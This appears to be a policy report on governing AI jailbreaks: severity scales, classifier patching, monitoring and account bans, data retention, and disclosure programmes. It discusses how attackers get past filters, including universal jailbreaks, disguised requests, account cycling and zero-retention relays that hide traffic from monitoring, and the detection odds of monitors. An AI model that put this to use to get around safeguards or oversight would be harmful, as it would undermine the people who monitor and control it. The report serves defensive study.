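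It is also unclear what the baseline includes. Anthropic's examples are scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost one attacker about $206. If the baseline includes what people can get from a jailbroken Grok 4.5, the least protected strong model on the market will lower the severity grades for jailbreaks of every other developer's models, including those of careful developers. If the baseline excludes it, the scale will overstate uplift, since actual attackers can use jailbroken models. Including it makes the grade for a single finding more accurate, but it gives every developer an excuse to treat its own jailbreaks as less severe once one developer releases a poorly protected model.

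Log4Shell is a minor worry today partly because scanners detect it, which lets owners repair their systems. But a flaw that three AI models can find has not necessarily been fixed. An unrepaired flaw that any model can find might be more dangerous than an obscure one, even though a jailbreak that reveals it scores zero. That score would correctly reflect how little the jailbreak adds, but someone else would still have to deal with the danger from the flaw itself.

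Most of these arguments will be about the lowest scores. Moving from 0 to 1 on capability gain matters much more than moving from 1 to 2, because the other three axes don't count at 0. A public prompt that works first time on a wide range of tasks is graded informational if reviewers decide that it gives no uplift, but if they decide that it gives a little, its high scores on the other axes count towards its grade. A developer that wants a low grade therefore has a strong reason to argue for a 0 on capability gain.

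### Grading one's own model

Under the draft, the developer decides that point. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many of the leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers currently listen to its findings but "contest severity", set their own timetable for updates and don't promise to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this too, since outside testers would have more influence if developers had less. But developers would presumably be less receptive to a tester with fewer contacts.

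The floor gives some protection because once a developer has scored the axes, it can't lower the total just because it feels too high. But the developer still chooses the scores, and a company facing a suspended product or an angry regulator will be easily persuaded that existing tools do the same thing. Publishing the axis scores with the list of comparison models and the number of tries would help more, because outsiders could then rerun the comparison and dispute specific points.

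Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will have the same credibility problem as software vendors that rate their own flaws. It favours moving the work to an industry body, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The essay discloses that its author is a founding member of the scoring project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have people among the founding members, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

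CNAS proposes that the government assess jailbreaks through the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US Department of Commerce. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. Cross-industry testing is the step a single developer is least able to do, because it can buy access to a rival's public model but can't see how the model behaves behind its filters. A government has its own reasons to want a high or low grade, particularly after it has acted. Still, two graders with different interests are better than one, and a disagreement between them over a named axis of severity would be easier to settle than the argument in June was.

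### What a biological scale would need

Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, and several parts of it would not carry over to biology.

The capability axis measures whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices". This suits hacking, where novices already have plenty of ready-made tools. In biology, much of the worry is about novices. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes one example of an intolerable capability as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons. A biological scale would need to score help for novices and help for trained groups separately, because a jailbreak that merely saves an expert some reading might help a novice substantially.

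Measuring that help is also slow. The Forum describes a "threat simulation" in which novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The uplift is the difference in their success rates. Recruiting participants and running the study takes far longer than a response team has. A faster approach might measure the unfiltered model's uplift once, before launch, and then estimate how much of the model's ability a particular jailbreak preserves, using harmless questions with known answers as Nikolić and colleagues did. A jailbreak that barely reduced accuracy would keep most of the unfiltered model's uplift. The estimate would be rough, since losing a tenth of the accuracy could ruin a procedure with many steps, but a team could have it within a day.

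Biology also has no equivalent of patching. Log4Shell became less dangerous as owners updated their software, but nobody can protect people against a pathogen that quickly. Information that is already public still gives no uplift, but the fact that it is public is much less reassuring when nobody has built a defence in response. A biological scale would probably need a separate score for the size of the possible harm. A cyber scale can use a real flaw as an example once people have fixed it, but worked examples at the top of a biological scale would be close to a list of what to ask for. The public version would therefore have to be vague, and outsiders would find the grades harder to check.

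*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a scoring system from 0DIN, a company that handles reports of AI vulnerabilities. The system rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10 and covers chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation, illicit drugs and copyright violations. Each part of the score measures how much prohibited content the model produced, which makes the system quick, consistent and useful for sorting reports. But an answer copied faithfully from a textbook would presumably score high, so the score doesn't measure capability gain.

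Anthropic must already have some way of comparing biological jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system's findings, taken together, to be at least as substantial as those of all the bounty participants, and Anthropic declared it complete in October. Counting jailbreaks can't show which of two sets is more substantial, so whatever Anthropic used to compare them would be a natural starting point for a published scale.

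### The scale since July

Anthropic's 30 June outline had only the four axes, with a sentence or two on what would score high or low. The fuller draft a few days later added the five levels, the rule about zero uplift, the floor and the reasons for going above it. It also changed discoverability slightly. Originally, a technique scored low if finding it took specialist knowledge, but under the fuller draft it could also score low because a trusted reporter was keeping quiet about it, so the grade depends on how people behave as well as on how hard the technique is to find.

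Anthropic asked for comments and said it expected the scale to change. On 28 November its page still described the scale as an early draft.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble Anthropic's first three axes. The two scales are probably related, since Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum and had agreed in June to draft a common scale, though the resemblance alone doesn't prove it. A single industry scale would avoid what Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome, in which each developer and each regulator invents its own, but the Forum's members would still be writing the rules for grading their own models.

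## Patching a jailbreak

Developers usually patch a confirmed jailbreak by retraining a classifier, because this is much faster than retraining the main model. The fullest public account of such patching comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a filter for AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largely automated process Sangfor has used to update this filter since April 2026.

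### From 30 examples to a new filter

Sangfor's staff start by confirming the jailbreak and collecting at least 30 examples, with a description of how it works. This takes about two hours and is almost the only manual step. Ming and colleagues keep it manual because an attacker who could add false examples to a fully automatic process might train the filter to let attacks through.

A filter trained on 30 examples might memorise their wording, so language models identify the disguise the examples share and apply it to other requests, producing about 4,000 training examples in five hours. Half of these are harmless requests in the same disguise, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. Sangfor's filter had that problem with role-play. In tests, it caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the patch, it caught 98% of the harmful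 requests and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

Other AI systems then check the labels and run the current filter on the new examples. They keep every example that the filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and a sample of the rest. This takes about three hours, and retraining takes six more.

The retrained filter gets an F1 score out of 100, which falls both when it misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. If it scores at least 95 on the new jailbreak and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one, it is ready to deploy. If it scores below 90, the process returns to generating new training data, and anything in between means about eight hours of corrective training. After two failures, a person takes over. A successful patch takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand.

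If half the test requests are harmful, a filter that catches 97% of them and blocks 7% of the harmless ones would still reach the passing score of 95. A team therefore also has to test the filter on ordinary requests unrelated to the jailbreak. When Sangfor tracked six general safety benchmarks over six updates, five scores rose and the sixth fell by a quarter of a point.

Deploying a new classifier can take longer than training it. A cautious developer might first run it silently beside the old one and compare what each would block, then switch it on for a small share of users. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but that deploying it can take days.

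The team then has to watch for regressions, since a patch for one jailbreak can reopen another. Sangfor retrains from the same base model each time, using the examples it has kept from every earlier patch. Old jailbreaks therefore stay in the training data, and staff can discard a bad update without losing anything else. The filter scored 96.7 on the first jailbreak right after the patch for it and 96.2 five updates later.

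In about two months, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, which were either jailbreaks or types of harmful content the filter hadn't been trained to detect. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples weren't proficient in. The process also handles only single exchanges, so it wouldn't help with a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation.

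### Where learning from a few examples began

The idea of patching from a handful of examples goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had publicly broken even advanced defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues proposed that developers concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six known jailbreak strategies and three models, each with a filter on incoming requests. They gave the defence one or more successful examples of each strategy, and a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. They compared five ways of using the imitations, measuring how often new attacks succeeded with the same strategies and with altered versions, such as one with an extra layer of disguise.

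Retraining the filter worked best. With a single example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for strategies the filter had seen and by 93.6% for altered versions. Training with all the imitations, rather than the original examples alone, lowered the success rate across both kinds of test from about 12% to 1.3%.

The 15-fold figure is for variations on known strategies, so it is little evidence of how well the patched filter would block a jailbreak based on a new idea. The attackers also weren't adjusting to the patched filter, as real ones would. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the training data included harmless conversations from the same collection Peng and colleagues used for that test, which probably made the increase smaller than it would otherwise have been.

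Anthropic later ran a somewhat more realistic test. It took about 16,000 prompts from red-teamers, split them by date, and trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier also blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought adding harmless biology examples to the training data would probably fix that.

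Some later work also tries to automate the detection of new jailbreaks. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *AdaptiveGuard*, a small filter that flags prompts unlike anything in its training data and updates itself on them. It typically needed only two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack. But when Ming and colleagues compared it with their own product on Sangfor's traffic, it never detected two new kinds of harmful request, both forms of misinformation written in ordinary language. It couldn't start retraining on these requests unless a person or another system detected them first.

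*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes another way to update a filter, by editing the written rules and generating new training data from them. This suits cases where the developer has drawn the boundary in the wrong place. If the rules already forbid a request but a new disguise gets it past the filter, the developer needs to train the filter on examples of that disguise.

### Why not retrain the model?

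A developer could instead teach the main model to refuse. Ming and colleagues consider this too expensive to repeat for every new jailbreak, and Yang and colleagues add that it can make a model less creative. It also requires far more testing before release, because retraining might make the model worse at something unrelated, whereas a bad classifier blocks things it shouldn't but leaves the model's other answers unchanged.

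Retraining reaches further than a classifier in one respect, because the refusals stay with the model wherever it runs, while a classifier protects only the services that use it. This matters little when the developer hosts the model, since one classifier update covers every user at once. If the model's weights are open, users can leave out the classifier and can also remove the refusals for little money.

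A classifier patch doesn't always carry over to the developer's other models either. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read a model's internal activity. The patterns in that activity differ between models, so OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each one.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing out that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each view holds for some jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but allowed weeks to months for attacks that exposed a basic weakness in the design.

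*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) introduced the exchange classifier, an example of the slower kind of fix. More training examples for the older output classifier wouldn't have been enough, because it didn't have access to the question.

### The June patch to Fable 5

According to CNAS, the US government imposed its export controls on Fable 5 in June after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days later. It hasn't said when the classifier was ready, so those 18 days include an unknown amount of negotiation and review.

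Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they described the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

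The 99% figure covers one technique. The classifier may also stop other ways of obtaining the same behaviour, but Anthropic published no number for those. It also did not say how many prompts it tried or how much they differed. Even with no failures, a tester would need about 300 independent attempts to be 95% confident that the true block rate was above 99%.

The figure also applies to single attempts, and even a 1% chance of success adds up over many tries. It may add up more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent, because a classifier tends to label the same prompt the same way each time.

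The patch also didn't affect other companies' models, some of which could do everything in Amazon's report. So could Opus 4.8, which receives the requests Fable 5 blocks. If the new classifier blocked a request about the flaws in that report, the user might have got much the same answer from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervened. The patch may still have been worthwhile if someone could have extended the technique to flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

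Anthropic said that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Anthropic itself classes debugging as a benign use that the filters shouldn't block.

### Loosening the filters again

By September Anthropic had reversed part of the patch by letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's technique had obtained in June. Anthropic described the resulting 60% drop both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions, but these measures differ because some interventions are correct. Two outside organisations tested the new cyber safeguards, and Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

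The August biology update was much like a jailbreak patch, except that it loosened the classifier, cutting fallbacks by about 85%. The work took several weeks, and Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

In June, Anthropic published how much of the attack its new classifier blocked, but not the increase in false positives. In August, it published the drop in fallbacks, but not the rate of missed attacks. Outsiders need both measures for each update to judge whether it improved the classifier or only moved its threshold.

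### An endless chase, or a rising cost?

Sceptics think patching never ends, because each fix stops one jailbreak and attackers find another. OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5.6 seems to fit this pattern, since the institute kept finding universal jailbreaks even as OpenAI repeatedly improved the system.

The more hopeful reading is that each patch removes an easy method and leaves attackers with harder ones. Sangfor's results offer some support. Its early patches held through later updates, and they also worked on other researchers' versions of the same jailbreaks, which the filter had never trained on. The increase the institute found between two systems, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, also supports this reading. But that improvement may be due more to new kinds of safeguard than to patches, and CNAS notes that the advantage has shifted back and forth between attackers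 and defenders. In February 2026, a new automated attack method made jailbreaks easier to find again, regardless of earlier patches.

Faster patches reduce the time attackers can use each jailbreak, even if they keep finding new ones at the same rate. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be available no more than one day in every five to ten. To stay within that limit, a new one could appear at most every 15 to 30 days if each takes three days to fix, or every 50 to 100 days if each takes ten. Sangfor's 15 threats in two months were more than its old manual process could have handled, since its capacity was three or four a month.

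Whether a short gap is safe enough depends on what an attacker can do during it. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm. In its case for its safeguards, Anthropic assumes that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a patch would probably interrupt the work. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

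Published figures on how long fixes take are scarce, and they measure different things.

| Source | What it timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Building and evaluating a classifier | About 1.5 to 2.5 hours |
| Anthropic, 2025 | An expected fix by adjusting classifiers | Often 1 to 10 days |
| Ming and colleagues, 2026 | Confirming a threat and retraining the filter | 16 to 24 hours |
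| Anthropic, June 2026 | Export controls to announcement of the new classifier | 18 days |

None of these records how long a major developer took to fix each jailbreak after it was first reported. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that developers' response times remained opaque, and proposed that an independent body publish how long fixes take for each model. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but the promise sets no deadline for finishing the fix.

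The number of hours the same skilled team needs to break the system after each patch is a better test of patching than time-to-fix alone, because a developer could patch quickly forever without making the next jailbreak any harder to find. If the hours keep rising while the false-positive rate stays level, patching is making the system harder to break, but if they stay flat, the developer is only reacting to each new jailbreak. It would also help to know how often a patched jailbreak returns with small changes.

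Sangfor's scores partially record recurrence for one small filter. The closest equivalent for the leading models is OpenAI's account of its rounds with the institute. OpenAI reported that jailbreaks often took only hours to develop, but didn't give a time for each round. OpenAI and the institute presumably know those times, and publishing them would be an easy first step.

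## Monitoring use and acting on accounts

People may use a jailbreak before the developer patches it, and developers look for these people by monitoring stored traffic. A classifier has only moments to determine whether to block an exchange, but monitoring software can take hours and can compare a request with the same user's requests from the previous week or with current requests from other accounts.

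### Small requests that add up

A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, write requests for quotes and draft tender documents. Each request seemed mundane, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Together, the requests formed a plan to buy European-made goods through intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and ship them to Russia. The manager's briefings to the director openly described this as a way around European trade controls. No sensible filter would block a request for a price quote, so finding a case like this depends on looking at many requests together.

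A block can also start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute alter the chikungunya virus's transmissibility and ability to evade immunity. Investigators looked beyond the blocked request and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks relaying the traffic, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

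Investigators can sometimes connect accounts through the machines used to log in to them. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its operator logged in through the same relays as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

Monitoring also misses some misuse. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude in a daily propaganda operation for a local radio station, and Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from outside researchers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists outside reports among the ways the company finds violations, along with automated systems and human review.

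### How much bans hinder repeated attempts

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it wanted any remaining jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough that it could detect them before people used them at scale.

Suppose an attacker has one account, and each attempt to get a forbidden answer works with probability p. After each failure, the developer bans the account with probability d. Every attempt then ends in one of three ways:

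- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and the developer bans the account, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails and the account survives, so the attacker tries again.

The last outcome puts the attacker back where they started, so the chance of success before a ban depends only on the other two:

chance of success before a ban = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned when each attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, and about a 5% chance when that risk is 20%. Without bans, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

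| Chance of a ban after each failure | Chance that one account succeeds before a ban | Average attempts per account | Average number of accounts needed for one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 17 | 6 |
| 20% | 5% | 5 | 21 |

With bans, the attacker still needs 100 attempts on average to find the jailbreak, but has to spread them over more accounts. If a new account costs $20, a 20% ban rate makes the attacker spend about $420 on accounts. An attacker with ten accounts would succeed 39% of the time at that ban rate and 84% of the time at a 5% rate.

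The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that p and d never change, and that the attacker continues until a success or a ban. Real attackers learn from their failures, so p would probably rise, including from one account to the next. But d should also rise, because 50 slight variations on one failed prompt look much more suspicious than a single odd request. The developer can also link a new account to an old one and ban the new one before it has made many attempts. The formula counts one forbidden answer as a success, but an attack that needs dozens of answers gives the developer many more chances to notice it.

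New accounts seem easy to get. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the bans in May, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

### The 30-day rule

A developer can't compare this week's requests with last week's if it has deleted last week's. Before June, many business customers had zero data retention agreements, which meant Anthropic processed their prompts and answers without storing them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it ended this option for both models and required all their traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Ordinary subscribers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their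 conversations.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after software flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The company also promised not to train models on the data or use it for any purpose other than safety.

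The exception for flagged data may matter a good deal to security companies, given how many false flags they set off.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned customers that the data retention rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements and that they could avoid it only by using a different model. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published three days after launch, acknowledged that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but defended it as a way to study and counter jailbreaks.

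On 19 August, a competitor, OpenAI, offered these customers an alternative. It said it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

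Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced something similar. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 organisations helped design it. The customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of it, and alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to find people to deal with the alerts.

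The 30-day rule remains the default. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* applied it to six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. While Anthropic rolls out the new system, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work. Anthropic can withdraw this option, for instance after misuse.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can review flagged content |
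|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Mythos-class models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider for at least 30 days | A few approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's default for business software | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
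| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the content | OpenAI's reviewers |

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention. OpenAI can move a customer to Safety Retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it has to notify the customer in writing first. That notice is fair to an honest company with a rogue employee, but it also warns the attacker if the attacker is the customer.

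Sending alerts to the customer has a similar weakness. A bank will want to know if someone has stolen its access key, but a reseller that profits from disguising its users has no reason to act on an alert. The chikungunya platform had hidden its content behind a zero-retention service, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans. Anthropic can refuse the new arrangement to customers it doesn't trust, and its real-time classifiers run either way. But OpenAI's design seems to handle dishonest customers better, because OpenAI still receives a signal it can use to suspend an account.

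### Campaigns found after the damage

Anthropic's best-known case became public in November 2025. In mid-September, the company had detected a group using Claude to carry out most of the work of an espionage campaign. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The company spent ten days establishing the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the group's way of working.

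The most serious case in the 2026 report is probably a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's evidence matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Western agencies attribute this group to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

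The spies copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days working out how that system was built. They also took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Anthropic stopped the activity and shared intelligence with authorities where it thought this appropriate. Its account omits when the operation began and when the company noticed it, but judging by what the spies had already stolen, Anthropic noticed late.

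Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen access key for roughly three weeks and broke into a French retail chain during that time. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Investigators could reconstruct a three-hour attack from thirty days of stored traffic, but a review that runs once a day would usually be too late to stop it.

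Monitoring works better when harm builds up slowly. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites attracted much of a real audience. Biological research is also slow, so a ban might interrupt it early, at least until the researcher gets another account.

Not all of the operations in the report needed a jailbreak. In two of the biology cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interruption, because Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological abilities.

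### Bans and searches that affect innocent people

A developer that bans users more readily also bans more legitimate users. If each flag carries a 5% chance of a ban, an honest malware analyst who sets off 20 false flags in a month has a 64% chance of losing their account. A developer that wants to ban a high share of attackers therefore needs better evidence than flags, such as a long run of nearly identical prompts or a human reviewer's reading of the conversation. Both generally require a person or an automated system to examine stored content.

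Stolen API keys cause another kind of mistake, because the attacker's activity appears under the owner's name. If the developer closes the account, it cuts off the company whose key was stolen. Revoking the key and warning the owner would harm the owner less, but someone first has to notice the theft.

Anthropic said it wasn't claiming that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. One of them was openly looking for new painkillers. In several cases, Anthropic said it banned the researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, which is much easier to prove than bad intent.

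Customers who think OpenAI has wrongly suspended them can appeal and choose to share relevant information. OpenAI can't see the content, so an innocent customer may have to hand over the material that zero retention was meant to keep private. There are few figures on how many bans are mistaken or how many appeals succeed.

Monitoring intrudes on privacy beyond the review of individual flags. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Progress reports that a researcher had written with Claude also revealed a state programme to redesign toxins, even though the researcher had told Claude to keep the descriptions vague. Anthropic argues that such discoveries can give governments early warning of dangerous work. But they also involve a private company reading scientists'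 unpublished research and deciding which governments should hear about it.

### How much "no evidence of misuse" tells outsiders

The September report said that Anthropic had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. On 12 June, Anthropic had said that nobody had disclosed to it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That narrower statement covers only what others had told the company.

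Fable 5's clean record is probably due in part to people misusing it less. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked this work on stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. If the classifiers push people towards weaker models, investigators should expect to find less misuse on Fable 5.

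A clean record also depends on how good the search was. Suppose three groups are misusing a model and monitoring has a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. It would miss all three about 13% of the time. If the chance were 20%, it would miss all three about 51% of the time. Whenever monitoring missed all three, the developer would report "no evidence of misuse", and outsiders who don't know the detection rate couldn't tell how reassuring that is.

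Martin observes that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of the misuse it detects. Anthropic did publish technical traces of several attacks that security teams can look for on their own systems, and Microsoft had described the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July. An X user's complaint, quoted in The National (2026), that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified" is therefore too sweeping. It is much more reasonable when Anthropic reports finding nothing, since nobody outside the company can search the same traffic.

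Publishing findings of misuse also carries a risk for the developer. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, warned that some of the press would report only that criminals had used Claude, not that Anthropic's investigation had brought this to light. He thinks companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to. A developer that barely looks for misuse will have little to report, and may appear safer than one that investigates thoroughly.

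Outside testers could run harmless imitations of misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team. The developer could then publish how many it caught and how long each took to detect. The tests would need to include customers who keep their own data, because a developer that has handed the logs and alerts to its customers has even less basis for saying it has seen no misuse.

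## Reporting and disclosing a jailbreak

Developers don't catch every jailbreak in their own logs, so they also depend on outsiders to report them. Someone who finds one can report it privately, submit it to a bounty programme, post it publicly or keep quiet. That choice largely determines how many people know the method before the developer can block it.

### What each choice does to circulation

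A private report keeps the method between the finder and the developer. If nobody reads the report, though, the jailbreak keeps working, and the finder may eventually post the method out of frustration. A bounty programme offers money and a team that expects submissions, but it usually requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the finder to discuss the work.

Posting a jailbreak publicly gets the developer's attention immediately, but it also gives attackers the method. Some finders compromise by describing the result publicly and sending the prompts only to the developers. This warns people without giving attackers the prompts, but readers have to trust the finder's account.

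Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people only if it is hard to find. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, so keeping one of those secret protects almost nobody. A jailbreak that took hundreds of hours to find may stay rare for a long time, but the developer can't fix it unless someone reports it, and the finder might sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Anthropic's warning that a lack of legitimate, well-paid routes could push a malicious researcher towards the black market.

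Honest finders also have reason to keep quiet, because they could lose their accounts. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's usage policy and looks much like an attack in the logs. Software companies often address this risk with safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

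The withdrawal of Fable 5 probably added another reason, because anyone who relies on a model now knows that a jailbreak report can lead to everyone losing access to it for weeks.

That report had also reached the US government. According to CNAS, officials heard within days of the launch that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. A government can restrict a model, but only the developer can fix its safeguards, so anyone who reports a jailbreak to officials still needs a way to reach the developer.

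### Where a finder can send a report

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared five developers' routes for reporting jailbreaks and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one.

| Developer | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | The finder must apply, win acceptance and sign an NDA |
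| Anthropic | Bounty for the same four domains | The same |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone can submit without an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | Neither has room to describe a method |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A general safety email address | The company's bounty excludes problems with the model |
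| Meta | None through its vulnerability programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |

Anthropic launched the cyber programme in early July on HackerOne, a platform that many software companies use to receive security reports. Participants can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic allowed this openness because it badly needed to show a credible process after the government's intervention. They may be right, but biology reports are also more dangerous to leak, which would justify some of the difference between Anthropic's two programmes.

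A jailbreak scores lower on Anthropic's draft severity scale if its finder keeps it confidential. This does no harm in the cyber programme, which pays nothing. But if Anthropic ever tied rewards to the score, it would pay finders less for keeping a jailbreak confidential.

Google has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it expects them to take a long time to fix and prefers to collect reports through its products. Slow fixes are a problem for a disclosure programme, which normally promises a fix within some period. A developer that couldn't keep that promise would have jailbreaks due for publication while they still worked. But a developer has to learn about a jailbreak before it can start fixing it, and it can accept reports without promising a date.

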